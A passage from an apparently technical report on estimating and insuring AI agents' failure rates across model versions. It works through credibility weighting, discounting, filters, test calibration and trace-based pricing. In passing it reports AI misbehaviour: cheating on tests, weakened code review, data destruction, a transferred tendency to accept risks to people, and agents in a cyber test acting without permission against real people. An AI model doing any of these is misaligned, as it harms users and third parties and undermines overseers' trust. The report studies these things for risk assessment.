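The model assumes that family effects are independent, so it treats six families as six separate pieces of evidence about a seventh. This assumption is doubtful because developers train their models on much of the same public text and sometimes on the outputs of one another's models.

Tang and Yen (2026) showed in *Imprinting* that a tendency can pass between model families through harmless-looking data. They trained one copy of a Qwen model to accept risks to people when pursuing a goal, and another copy to avoid them. Both copies then answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the correct answers, none of them to harmful requests, and trained smaller models from several developers on them. In a separate test of business decisions, IBM's Granite model avoided harm in 28% of cases after training on the first copy's answers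 and in 52% after training on the second copy's.

About 2% of the word fragments in the answers accounted for much of the effect. Leaving them out of training shrank the gap for Granite by 59%, but the gap remained significant. Transfer was weaker when the teacher was a Mistral model, and Granite then showed little difference. Copying can therefore give two model families a shared tendency without making them similar overall.

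Other studies find that models from different developers make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more, even across developers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested 48 programs written by AI agents on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Programs by different agents often shared failures.

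These results show that models fail on the same inputs, not that they have similar failure rates. Two models can fail on the same hazard but at different rates, because one encounters it far more often. But shared mistakes suggest shared causes, which would make family effects correlated. Six families with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones, by the formula for effective sample size given earlier.

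When existing model families learned from the same sources, they resemble one another, so the hierarchical model underestimates how much families vary. Its forecast for a new family will be overconfident if that family learned from different sources. If the new family shares those sources, the other families' records are a better guide than the hierarchical model assumes. Adding an effect for a shared teacher or training source would handle both cases, but developers rarely disclose enough to define one.

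### A version unlike all before it

The normal distribution for version effects assumes that a new version comes from the same population as the old ones. A version with a new architecture, or one trained to work alone for days, may not. Weber and colleagues describe a way to allow for this by mixing two priors:

prior = (1 − w) × prediction from history + w × vague distribution.

Here w is the probability that the history is irrelevant to the new case. The vague distribution is wide enough to include almost any plausible rate. Schmidli, Gsteiger and colleagues (2014) explain in *Robust Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors in Clinical Trials with Historical Control Information* that adding this distribution makes the estimate respond faster when new data conflict with the old.

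Suppose a family's past versions had very similar failure rates, so the prediction for the next version is 20 failures per million tasks, with a log spread of only 0.3. The new version then fails 10 times in its first 100,000 tasks, a rate of 100 per million. The ordinary model's estimate rises only to about 37 per million, because it attributes most of the excess to chance. If the firm had set w to 10% and given the vague distribution a log spread of 2, the probability that the history is irrelevant would rise to 82% and the estimate to about 85 per million.

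The mixture matters most when old versions were similar. In the earlier worked example, versions differed widely, so the history carried little more weight than one failure, and the ordinary model would raise its estimate to about 83 even without the mixture.

On release day there are no data to show whether the new version conflicts with its family's record, so the estimate depends heavily on w. In the example with similar past versions, the ordinary model gives practically no chance that the new version fails more than 100 times per million tasks. The chance rises to about 2% when w is 10%, and about 4% when w is 20%. In Ozer and colleagues' cheating test, seven of 38 new versions differed from their predecessor by 30 percentage points or more, which suggests a w nearer 20% than 1% for that behaviour. For rare harms such as data loss, no family has a long enough record to show how often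 such breaks occur, so insurers must still choose w by judgement and should state their choice openly.

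## How fast should old experience be discounted?

The hierarchical model treats a family's versions as interchangeable, so a version retired two years ago counts as much in the next forecast as one released last month. If failure rates drift over time, the recent version predicts the next one better, by an amount that depends on how quickly the rates drift and how noisy each version's record is.

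### What baseball shows about old data

In *An Example of Credibility and Shifting Risk Parameters*, Mahler (1990) used baseball teams as a stand-in for insurance customers. The same 16 American teams played about 150 games a season from 1901 to 1960, so the data had no equivalent of late claims or departing customers. Mahler tried to predict the share of games each team would lose in the next season.

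Some teams were persistently better than others, but every team also changed. Mahler divided each team's record into five-year blocks. For every team, the chance that all the blocks came from one constant losing rate was at most 0.2%. The correlation between a team's results in two seasons fell from about 0.64 for consecutive seasons to 0.44 for seasons three years apart, 0.29 for five years and 0.10 for ten.

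Mahler then predicted each season from a team's past seasons and the league average. The table gives the mean squared error in squared percentage points.

| Past seasons used | Equal weight on each season | Best weight on each season |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 52 |
| 3 | 55 | 49 |
| 5 | 60 | 48 |
| 10 | 70 | 47 |

Adding nine more seasons of data raised the error by 35% when all seasons had equal weight, but lowered it by just under 10% with the best weights. Those weights gave 56% to the latest season and at most about 11% to any earlier one.

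Losing the latest season increased the error far more. When Mahler predicted from the season before last instead, the error rose from 49 to 66 in one league and from 56 to 71 in the other. This matters for AI incidents because late reports leave gaps mainly in the newest version's record, which is the most valuable one.

### When correlation fades with distance

Bühlmann's formula assumes that any two years of a customer's record are equally related, however far apart they are. Mahler (1998), in *Credibility with Shifting Risk Parameters, Risk Heterogeneity, and Parameter Uncertainty*, replaced this with a covariance that shrinks as the gap grows:

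covariance of years i and j = τ² × ρ^|i − j|

variance of a single year = τ² + σ².

As before, τ² is the variance of true rates between customers and σ² is the variance due to chance within a year. The new quantity, ρ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how persistent a customer's risk is from one year to the next. If ρ is 1, risks never change and Bühlmann's formula holds.

In one of Mahler's examples, τ² is 1,000, σ² is 5,000 and ρ is 0.9. The covariance is 900 for consecutive years, 810 for years two apart and 729 for years three apart, where Bühlmann's formula would assume 1,000 throughout. The best weights Zᵢ come from solving one linear equation for each past year k:

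Σᵢ Zᵢ × covariance(i, k) = covariance(k, next year).

Solving these equations gives the total weight on the customer's own record.

| Years of data | Constant risk (ρ = 1) | Changing risk (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.51 |

The record never gets much more than half the weight, however long it is. Mahler found a similar limit in an example with dice. One person rolls five dice, and before the next roll another person may replace them with dice that have more or fewer sides. All the past rolls together never get more than 53% of the weight.

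The half-life, the time the correlation takes to halve, is ln 0.5/ln ρ, or 6.6 years when ρ is 0.9. It may be far shorter for AI agents. In Mahler's model, the mean squared change between consecutive periods is 2τ²(1 − ρ). In the cheating test by Ozer and colleagues, this change between consecutive versions was about equal to τ², the variance around the family mean, which implies a ρ of about 0.5 and a half-life of one release. That estimate is rough because a few large jumps account for most of the mean squared change.

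Suppose data loss at the firm in the earlier examples had the same half-life, with six expected losses per version and a standard deviation across versions equal to 41% of the mean. The best forecast for the next version would then give roughly 23% of the weight to its predecessor, 6% to the version before that and 2% to everything older. The other 68% would go to the family's long-run mean.

### A rate that takes a random step at each release

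A long-run mean makes sense in baseball, where the average team must lose half its games because every win is another team's loss. AI failure rates have no similar constraint that returns them to a fixed level. We can instead assume that the rate takes a random step up or down at each release and stays there until the next. Actuaries use the term "evolutionary credibility" for methods that estimate changing rates, and engineers know this calculation as a Kalman filter.

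Let V be the sampling variance of one version's record, and let q be the variance of a step divided by V. Suppose that the estimate has a variance of kV once a version's record is complete. The next release adds a step, so the old estimate predicts the new rate with variance (k + q)V, while the new record has variance V. Weighting each by one divided by its variance gives the new record a share of

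(k + q)/(k + q + 1),

and the combined estimate has a variance of that share times V. After many releases the share settles at k, so

k = (k + q)/(k + q + 1)

k² + qk − q = 0

k = (−q + √(q² + 4q))/2.

The newest record gets weight k, and a record j releases older gets k(1 − k)^j.

Failure rates are easiest to analyze on a log scale, where the sampling variance is about one divided by the number of failures. Suppose the rate typically changes by a factor of about 1.5 at each release, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.4 on the log scale. The weights then depend on how many failures each version produces.

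| Expected failures per version | q | Newest record | One release older | Two releases older | All earlier records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 92% | 8% | 1% | under 1% |
| 6 | 1 | 62% | 24% | 9% | 6% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 27% | 20% | 14% | 39% |

The failure rate changes equally fast in every row. Old records add almost nothing to the estimate for the common failure, because the newest record alone gives a precise one, but they supply most of the information about the rare failure, so no single discount suits every kind of failure.

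Heavier use of one version also can't replace experience with several. Mahler similarly notes that watching 100 cars for ten years differs from watching 1,000 cars for one year, because a harsh winter affects all 1,000 at once. Twelve million tasks on one version give a precise estimate of that version's failure rate, but no information about how much rates change between releases.

### Discounting failures and exposure together

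The filter's logarithms fail when a version has no failures, and its weights are only approximate when there are few. A simpler version works with counts. At each release, the firm multiplies both its past failures and its past exposure by a discount factor d, then adds the new version's figures:

discounted failures = new failures + d × earlier discounted failures

discounted exposure = new exposure + d × earlier discounted exposure.

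The estimated rate is total failures divided by total tasks, and both totals need the same discount. If the firm discounted only the failures, its old tasks would still count in full in the denominator, and the agent would appear to grow safer with every release.

If each version is used equally, the weights match the filter's when d = 1 − k, and the memory is about 1/(1 − d) releases. The five past versions in the credibility example lost data 4, 6, 14, 5 and 11 times in 1.2 million tasks each, and we assume here that they are listed in order of release.

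| d | Memory in releases | Discounted failures | Discounted tasks | Failures per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11 | 1.2 million | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 18 | 2.3 million | 7.7 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 28.7 | 4.0 million | 7.1 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 40 | 6.0 million | 6.7 |

When a sixth version arrives, the firm discounts the totals again before using it. With d = 0.5, they become 9 failures in 1.16 million tasks. The estimate is still 7.7 per million, but its 95% interval widens from 4.6–11.7 to 3.5–13.6.

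Discounting also limits how low an upper bound on the failure rate can go when no failures have been observed. With d = 0.5 and 1.2 million tasks per version, the discounted exposure never exceeds 2.4 million tasks. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the data-loss rate therefore cannot fall below 1.25 per million, even if no version ever loses data.

Medical statisticians use the same device, which they call a power prior, to borrow data from earlier clinical trials. They raise the likelihood of the old data to a power a between 0 and 1. For N failures in exposure E, with failure rate λ, the Poisson likelihood is proportional to

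λ^N × e^(−λE),

and raising it to the power a gives

λ^(aN) × e^(−λaE).

A power prior raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a, which has the same effect as multiplying both the old failure count N and the old exposure E by a. If old records are discounted by a factor d at every release, a record j releases old gets a power of d^j. An analyst can try to estimate the power from how well the old and new data agree, but a new version with no failures or only one provides little evidence about whether they do.

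### A test on insurance data

Morris added this kind of decay to the Bühlmann-Straub formula and estimated the discount factor together with the credibility weights. Morris fitted the model to the yearly loss ratios (losses divided by premiums) of the 96 commercial vehicle insurers discussed earlier, using data from 2001–2005, and tested it on 2006 and 2007.

The new model's premium-weighted squared error was 25% lower than the standard formula's (90% interval 7% to 42%). Decay probably accounts for most of the gain. When Morris improved the standard formula one step at a time, the error fell by about 26% in total, including 17.5 percentage points at the decay step.

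| Size of insurer | Estimated yearly discount factor | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.60 | 0.27 to 0.90 |
| Medium | 0.84 | 0.44 to 0.98 |
| Large | 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.28 |

Older experience lost its usefulness fastest for the large insurers, as the filter predicts. Their latest year was already a precise measurement, while the smaller companies needed several years to average out chance. An insurer of AI agents should likewise expect to discount old experience faster for customers that run millions of tasks a day than for those that run a few hundred.

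The gain was not universal. Adding decay in the stepwise version increased the error for small insurers by 34%, although estimating everything together avoided this. On general liability insurance, the model that had performed best on vehicle insurance did 1.3% worse than the standard formula. In simulations with drifting risks, a model with estimated decay beat the standard formula in 33 of 50 trials. Morris also had ten years of data on 96 companies, while an analyst of AI agents may have only a handful of versions, too few to estimate a discount factor well. Reporting results for several plausible values would be safer.

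### Steady drift and sudden breaks

The filter assumes that the failure rate changes by a typical amount at every release. Failure rates may instead stay level for several releases and then jump, as cheating rates did in July 2026. A filter tuned to slow drift is slow to catch up with a jump. Suppose the newest record gets 27% of the weight and the true rate jumps from 5 to 20 per million. The estimate would average about 9 after one release, 12 after two and 14 after three. It would take more than seven releases to cover 90% of the jump, which is over a year for a firm that changes models every two months.

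The same filter's estimates also lag behind a steady trend. If every release cut the failure rate by a fifth, they would eventually settle at about three times the true rate.

A change-point rule instead handles jumps by discarding all earlier data when a new record looks too unlike the old ones. If the firm expects six data losses, it might discard its history whenever a version has fewer than 2 or more than 11. Even if the failure rate hasn't changed, this happens by chance about once in 27 releases, so the firm has roughly a one-in-five chance of a false alarm each year. A false alarm is particularly harmful because it occurs only when the newest record is misleading, and the firm then keeps that record and discards the good ones. The rule also misses many real changes, since a version with twice the old failure rate would trigger it only 54% of the time.

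The mixture prior described earlier is a compromise. The firm gives each release some probability of a break and updates that probability with the new version's record. The table compares the three methods when the old rate was 5 per million. The mixture uses an 18% probability of a break, which is the share of large changes in the cheating test. For the new rate after a break, it uses an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 per million.

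| Data losses in 1.2 million tasks | Filter | Change-point rule | Mixture | Probability of a break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 7% |
| 12 | 6.4 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 30% |
| 20 | 8.2 | 16.7 | 15.0 | over 99% |

The mixture stays close to the filter with 12 losses, which could easily be bad luck, but gives almost no weight to the history with 20. Its estimate depends on the assumed probability of a break, but choosing a probability is easier to defend than assuming that breaks never happen or that any unusual record proves one.

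### Counting releases instead of months

All these methods need a unit of age, and for AI models the number of releases is usually better than the number of months. If a version stays the same while in service, its first month of data describes it as well as its last, so discounting by month would waste good evidence. Two versions released close together can also be very different. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol came out in the same month, but only GPT-6 Sol cheated in Ozer and colleagues' test.

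Old experience should be discounted separately for changes to safeguards and working conditions. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) allow a self-driving car's failure rate to change when a developer thoroughly retrains one of its components or when the car moves to another country. For an AI agent, removing human approval or giving it access to a production database could matter more than a new model.

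Some changes have no date, such as users gradually approving more actions without looking, so a small monthly discount is still useful. The weight on an old record could be

weight = d₁^(releases) × d₂^(safeguard changes) × d₃^(months).

If a record's weight is multiplied by 0.5 for each model release, 0.7 for each safeguard change and 0.98 for each month since, a record from two releases, one safeguard change and five months ago gets a weight of 0.5² × 0.7 × 0.98⁵, or about 16%. These factors are illustrative, and the right ones depend on what the record measures. When the model changes, the firm has little reason to discount its count of test suites that share a database with the live site, but good reason to discount its record of how often agents destroyed data when they encountered such a suite.

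### When each failure leads to a repair

So far the rate could move in either direction. Software reliability growth models assume that it tends to fall, because developers repair the fault behind each failure. In the Goel-Okumoto model, a program starts with an expected number of faults, a, and testing reveals each one at a constant rate, b. The expected number of failures by time t and the failure rate at that time are

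m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

rate = abe^(−bt).

Suppose the software around an agent starts with 50 faults, and each has a 2% chance per day of causing its first failure. The failure rate starts at one a day. After 60 days, the team has repaired about 35 faults and the rate has fallen to 0.3 a day.

The Littlewood-Verrall model allows for repairs that fail. It draws the failure rate after each repair from a gamma distribution whose mean declines as repairs accumulate, so the rate falls on average but can rise after any particular repair. If the distribution has a shape parameter of 2 and each repair lowers the mean by 9%, the next repair has a 46% chance of making the program worse. Allowing for failed repairs is more realistic for complicated software, but the failure rate varies so much that it takes many failures to see the trend.

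There are many competing models, and a 1987 textbook by Musa, Iannino and Okumoto discussed 18. According to the Shape of Code blog post *good enough*, there isn't enough data to be confident that any one of them consistently predicts better than the others. Zhao and colleagues used such models to forecast how often human drivers would have to take over from self-driving cars. They consider the forecasts useful for planning but argue against basing safety decisions on an extrapolated trend.

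The models also fit AI agents poorly because fixes to agents may not last. A repair to ordinary code usually stays in place until someone edits that code. A language model's behaviour depends on shared parameters, and retraining can change all of them, so correcting one fault may revive another. A new version built from a different base model may lack the earlier correction altogether. In the security tests described earlier, some newer models brought back flaws that their predecessors had avoided.

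If a release in the example undid a fifth of the 35 repairs, the next version would start with 22 faults instead of 15, and its failure rate would be nearly 50% higher than the growth model predicts. Repairs outside the AI model, such as giving test suites a separate database or removing an agent's production credentials, are more durable because they stay in place when the firm changes models. Growth models therefore suit the firm's own systems better than the AI model it rents.

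### Is the new version "no worse than" the old one?

Safety assessors often make a more modest claim about a replacement: it is at least as safe as the system it replaces. French railway law requires changes to leave safety "at least equivalent", and American regulators can clear a medical device that is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, turned this idea into a probability. Let c be the assessor's confidence that the new system's failure probability is no higher than the old one's. If the old failure probability is known to be p, then before any testing the new system's expected failure probability could be as high as

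1 − (1 − p)c.

If c is 1, the bound is p. With any doubt, the bound becomes very high, because if the new system is worse, it might fail every time. An assessor who is 90% confident that the new system is no worse still cannot rule out a failure rate of one task in ten.

A short clean record removes most of that doubt. The table shows the results of conservative Bayesian inference for the firm's new version. This method uses the least favourable prior consistent with the assessor's beliefs. The calculation assumes that tasks are independent and that the old version's failure rate is known to be exactly 5 per million.

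| Clean tasks | Highest expected rate per million, 90% confidence | Highest expected rate per million, 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| 20,000 (one day) | 7.0 | 18.9 |
| 200,000 (ten days) | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| 1.2 million (two months) | 5.0 | 5.2 |

After ten clean days, even an assessor who began with 50% confidence can claim a rate close to the old one. Reaching that claim from the new version's record alone would take much longer. But the worst case is always that the new version is exactly as bad as the old one, so the bound never falls below 5, and the assessor needs other evidence to show an improvement.

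Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's probability distribution as the new system's prior, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is better. The result can be too optimistic, although the choice seems cautious. Suppose the old system was equally likely to have a failure rate of zero or 10 per million tasks. With that prior, a million tasks without a failure almost rule out the higher rate and leave an expected rate of about 0.0005 per million. Now suppose the new system is better because its higher possible rate is 1 per million instead of 10. A system with that rate often completes a million tasks without a failure, so the expected rate afterwards is about 0.27 per million, almost 600 times the estimate from the old prior.

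The argument works best when a new system does the same job in the same environment as the old one, as with the nuclear plant protection systems that Littlewood and colleagues describe. AI releases rarely meet that condition, because users tend to give a more capable model longer tasks and more access. Past releases also give little reason for high confidence, because some did worse than the models they replaced. In the public coding logs, Claude Opus 4.6 weakened review more often than Opus 4.5, and in the cheating test one DeepSeek version did far worse than its predecessor. Other releases were much safer than the versions they replaced, but a developer's general claim of improvement doesn't show that a particular failure has become rarer.

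The firm has a stronger case for relying on old experience when it keeps the same model and only tightens a safeguard. An agent that loses permission to delete backups should be no more likely to destroy data than before, so its old record gives a cautious estimate of the new failure rate. That estimate could still be too low if staff respond to the added protection by checking the agent's work less carefully.

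## Can tests before release stand in for missing experience?

The methods so far estimate a new version's failure rate mostly from older versions until it has its own record. Tests provide data about the new version itself before anyone relies on it for real work. But test conditions are artificial, so a firm can't assume that the failure rate in tests will match the rate in real use. It also needs to know how test results have compared with real failures in the past.

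### From a test rate to a deployment rate

The simplest way to describe the link is a straight line on a log scale, fitted over past versions:

log(deployment rate) = a + b × log(test rate) + error.

The constant a is the general gap between the test and real use. The slope b is the share of a change in the test rate that carries over to real use. If b is 1, a version that fails half as often in the test also fails half as often in use, and if b is 0, the test has no predictive value. The error, which has standard deviation s, is the distance between a version's actual rate and the line.

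This method requires the relation between the test failure rate and the real failure rate to stay stable from one version to the next, though the rates themselves can change. A new version could be ten times safer than the last and the forecast would still hold, provided its test rate fell as the line predicts. If the relation shifts, the forecast fails even when the real failure rate hasn't changed.

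Suppose an insurer has enough customers to know the data-loss rates of six past versions well. It has also tested each version by recreating a situation where agents tend to destroy data.

| Version | Test failures | Data losses per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 12 |
| B | 25% | 5 |
| C | 30% | 9 |
| D | 12% | 4 |
| E | 20% | 8 |
| F | 10% | 3 |

The best-fitting line has a = −0.90, b = 0.90 and s = 0.25. If a seventh version fails 15% of the time in the test, the line predicts about 4.6 data losses per million tasks. The 95% range is wide, from 2.2 to 9.9, because six versions determine the line only roughly.

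As with the hierarchical model, we can express the value of a test's forecast as the number of real failures that would be equally informative. That number is about 1/s² if the line is known accurately. The last column shows how long the firm in the earlier examples, with 20,000 tasks a day and five losses per million tasks, would take to record that many failures.

| s | 95% range, either way | Value in failures | Time to record them |
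|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.6-fold | 16 | 160 days |
| 0.5 | 2.7-fold | 4 | 40 days |
| 1 | 7.1-fold | 1 | 10 days |
| 1.5 | 19-fold | 0.4 | 4 days |

Running more test sessions doesn't reduce s. A hundred sessions with 25 failures already give the failure rate on the test to within about 17%, and a million would give it almost exactly, but neither would show how far this version's behaviour in use departs from the line.

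The slope can be low when the test measures a different behaviour from the one that matters. Four of the versions that Ozer and colleagues tested for cheating also took part in the rebuilt incidents described earlier. Across these four, the slope between the cheating rate and the harm rate is about 0.16, if we count the version that never cheated as having half a failure in 60 episodes. Halving the cheating rate went with only about 10% less harm. Four versions are too few to settle the figure, but an insurer that assumed a slope of 1 would have expected harm to halve.

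### Why insurers want to price from tests

Insurers usually enter a new market by offering limited cover and expanding it as claims data accumulate. Trout and colleagues argue that this won't work for AI agents. Actuarial models depend on losses being stable or changing gradually, but the length of tasks that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. New uses, safeguards and weaknesses appear about as quickly. A customer's risk can therefore change greatly before their policy is renewed.

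At that pace, task length would grow eightfold during a one-year policy. If agents failed at a constant rate per hour of work, their failure rate per task would also rise eightfold. Last year's per-task rate would then be badly out of date, but the hourly rate would still be correct. Some of the staleness therefore comes from measuring exposure in tasks, and an insurer can reduce it by charging for the amount of work done.

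For the rest, Trout and colleagues propose a formula that does not depend on past claims:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) / (1 − profit margin).

Severity is the cost of an incident. Insurers can estimate it from past incidents, including similar mistakes by people, and from red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail as badly as possible. Exposure is ideally the customer's measured use of AI, not its revenue. The system factor adjusts for safeguards, the sector factor for the line of business, and the accumulation factor for one cause producing many claims at once.

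The probability comes from performance evaluations, which test the customer's own system on tasks like those it will face. Trout and colleagues call the results quasi-actuarial data because they form a table of failure rates like an actuary's but come from simulation. The results apply to the system now in use, with its own prompts and safeguards, while a table of industry losses averages across older systems. General benchmarks are less useful for this purpose, and Trout and colleagues would use them mainly to sort applicants and spot trends.

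Suppose the firm runs 7.3 million tasks a year, loses data five times per million tasks and pays $20,000 for each loss. Its expected annual loss is $730,000. With illustrative factors of 0.8 for the system, 1.3 for the sector and 1.25 for accumulation, and a 10% profit margin, the premium is about $1.05 million. If the probability of a loss came from a test with an s of 0.5, the 95% range for the premium would run from about $0.4 million to $2.8 million.

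The formula also makes it easy to count safeguards twice. If the evaluation covers the whole system, the measured failure rate already reflects the safeguards, and a further discount for them would make the premium too low.

Using an evaluation score directly as a probability means assuming that a is 0, b is 1 and s is small. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to use a first stage of frequent, labour-intensive audits to learn which evaluations best predict losses, and they don't claim to know that these assumptions hold. Their proposal also suits the lead author's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which issues a certification standard based on quarterly evaluations.

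### Can actuaries manage with thin data?

Actuaries have priced new risks without waiting for claims. Zhu (2026) points out in *Insurance of Agentic AI* that cyber insurance developed through measures of exposure, imagined scenarios and catastrophe models before insurers had extensive claims histories. A catastrophe model simulates many possible disasters and adds up what each would cost the insurer. Zhu expects insurance for agents to develop similarly, and regards developers' evaluations as evidence of how agents can fail, not as a substitute for loss experience.

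Insurers can also use credibility theory for a new product. The outside estimate then comes from market data or a similar existing product, according to Burning Cost (2026), a blog for insurance pricing specialists. For example, an insurer expanding pet insurance to a new region can start from its experience of insuring pets elsewhere. Trout and colleagues themselves note that insurers priced nuclear power risk remarkably accurately by the 1970s with very little data.

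Others are less confident in the traditional tools. An essay on climate risk from the Society of Actuaries calls credibility theory "fundamentally backward-looking" because it assumes the future will resemble a weighted average of the past. techUK (2026), a British trade association, reported a panel's conclusion that even 15 to 20 years of cyber incidents have limited predictive value because the threats change so quickly. Schneider and Szpruch argue in *The New Frontier* that agentic AI requires insurers to rethink how they measure and cover risk. Szpruch also co-wrote the report by Trout and colleagues.

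The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the outside estimate in the credibility formula can be a test's prediction instead of a figure from past experience. Credibility theory then determines how quickly real claims should replace that prediction, a rate that Trout and colleagues' formula doesn't specify.

### Starting from an engineering estimate

Otuteye, Rousseau and colleagues (2023), in *Projection of On-Road Liability Losses for Autonomous Driving*, developed a method of this kind for robotaxis. They begin with the number of miles that the developer expects its cars to drive per collision:

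injury claims = (miles driven / miles per collision) × share of collisions with some liability × chance of injury.

Suppose a fleet will drive 10 million miles with one collision every 100,000 miles, or 100 collisions in total. If the company is at least partly liable for 30% of them, and a fifth of those 30 collisions cause injuries, the insurer should expect six injury claims.

Otuteye and colleagues estimate the cost per claim by starting with the figure for ordinary commercial vehicles and adjusting it for factors such as speed, passengers and hours of operation. To adjust for speed, they multiply by the square of the ratio of the robotaxis' average speed to the commercial vehicles'. Robotaxis averaging 20 miles an hour would therefore have claims 56% smaller than commercial vehicles averaging 30, all else equal. They then use credibility weighting to combine this estimate with the fleet's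 own claims.

The weak point is the number of miles per collision, because it is a safety target that includes improvements the developer expects to make during the policy. If the developer is too optimistic, the premium will be too low until the insurer corrects it using claims. A collision rate measured in tests would be a safer starting point.

The same method works for the firm's agent. Say a test with an s of 0.5 predicts 2.5 data losses per million tasks. That prediction carries about the same weight as four losses in 1.6 million tasks. If the new version then loses data six times in 1.2 million tasks, the combined estimate is

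(4 + 6) / (1.6 + 1.2) ≈ 3.6 per million.

The version's own record has 43% of the weight after two months.

### Pricing an agent from its traces

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting insurance premiums from traces, which are logs of the actions an agent takes during a task, because a model that is harmless in a test environment can be ruinous in a bank. The unit of insurance is one task by one customer, together with its trace.

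Fixed rules score each action on how irreversible it is, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, when it occurs in the run and how clearly a loss could be attributed to it. Irreversibility multiplies the rest, so an action that only reads data can't create a loss. The expected claim is

L = p × v × (1 − ρ) × average insured loss,

where p is the chance of a claim, v is a measure of how clearly the agent's actions caused the loss, and ρ is the share the customer bears. The average insured loss takes account of the deductible and the policy limit. With a 0.1% chance of a claim, a v of 0.8, a customer share of 10% and an average insured loss of $50,000, the expected claim is $36. The premium adds a margin to L and a charge based on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

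On 25,000 simulated tasks, this method had an average pricing error of $569, compared with about $17,700 when everyone who used the product was charged the same price. The single price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged some financial firms by up to $55,000. These figures show how much customers could differ, but not that the method predicts real claims, because Xu and colleagues generated the losses with the same kind of rules that the method uses for pricing. Human experts accepted 295 of 300 of the resulting labels, which supports the view that the rules are reasonable judgements.

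Results on real traces were much weaker. In 5,000 runs by coding agents, the score ranked a bad run above a good one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the sequence of actions did so 68% of the time, though an insurer would find its scores harder to explain to a customer.

Traces are still useful for a new version because risky actions are far more common than losses. Within days, a firm could learn whether the new version deletes files or changes live systems more often than its predecessor. But turning a trace score into a probability requires two fitted constants, which Xu and colleagues recalibrate for each field of work. Those constants could change with a new version, as could the line relating test rates to deployment rates. Xu and colleagues also limit the method to agents with a defined role and restricted permissions, and conclude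 that a general-purpose agent is not insurable by itself.

### What insurers cover now

Most insurance coverage of AI agents is unintentional. According to Trout and colleagues, over 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk in March 2026 was "silent", meaning it came from cyber, professional liability and other policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it.

Insurers have begun to close this gap with exclusions. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have also filed their own exclusions, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such forms.

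A smaller group of insurers covers AI explicitly. Some add AI cover to existing policies, usually with conditions or a lower limit, according to the Geneva Association, an insurance research body. Others sell separate policies for harms such as false statements, data leaks and copyright infringement, with limits of up to $50 million by July 2026. Trout and colleagues describe these products as expensive, scarce and often narrow. Examples in The Actuary Magazine's *Insights* include AXA XL's additions to existing cover, Munich Re's aiSure policy and performance warranties from the start-up Armilla AI.

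Both silent cover and exclusions slow learning about failure rates. Under silent cover, a database deleted by an AI may appear in the insurer's records as an ordinary cyber claim, and under an exclusion there is no claim. Explicit cover would give insurers the failure rates in deployment that they need to calibrate their tests.

Trout and colleagues also recommend excluding losses caused by the underlying model, to avoid claims from many customers at once. Insurers would then mainly cover losses caused by the customer's own configuration, where past experience stays relevant for longer. But customers would have no cover for losses caused by a new version that is worse than the last, and adjusters would need detailed logs to tell whether the model or the configuration caused a loss.

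### Unrealistic tasks and rare failures

A test can be far harsher than ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents internet access and turned off some safety filters for one of its cybersecurity tests. In July 2026 it discovered that some agents had acted without permission against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 10 such runs out of 122. Claude Mythos 5 did this in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

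An insurer should expect a rate far below 21% in an office. Anthropic, writing about similar incidents in its own tests, judged such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are on. Even a large gap between test and office rates doesn't harm the forecast if it stays the same for every version, because the constant a accounts for it.

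The gap changes whenever testers change the test. The institute no longer gives agents internet access by default, so its later results aren't directly comparable with its earlier ones. Trout and colleagues want insurers to keep updating their tests as agents and attacks develop. This makes sense for finding new weaknesses, but it disrupts the record needed for calibration. An insurer can update its tests and preserve that record by keeping a fixed set of tasks alongside the new ones, and by running the old and new tests on the same model version whenever the tests change.

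Tests can also miss rare failures. At five data losses per million tasks, a realistic test of 1,000 tasks has only a 0.5% chance of producing even one. Testers can instead recreate the dangerous situation in every session. In the earlier example, the firm's agent met such a situation 20 times per million tasks and destroyed data in a quarter of those cases. A hundred staged sessions would produce about 25 failures, as many as the firm would see in 250 days of use. The firm can then multiply the test's failure rate by the rate of encounters in its logs to estimate how often it will lose data.

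Testing before release works only for dangers that someone has thought to test for. If untested situations cause a third of the losses, the estimate will be a third too low. The firm can correct for a constant shortfall, but a version that takes on new kinds of work may fail in new ways, as OpenAI's model for very long tasks did.

### Models that recognise a test

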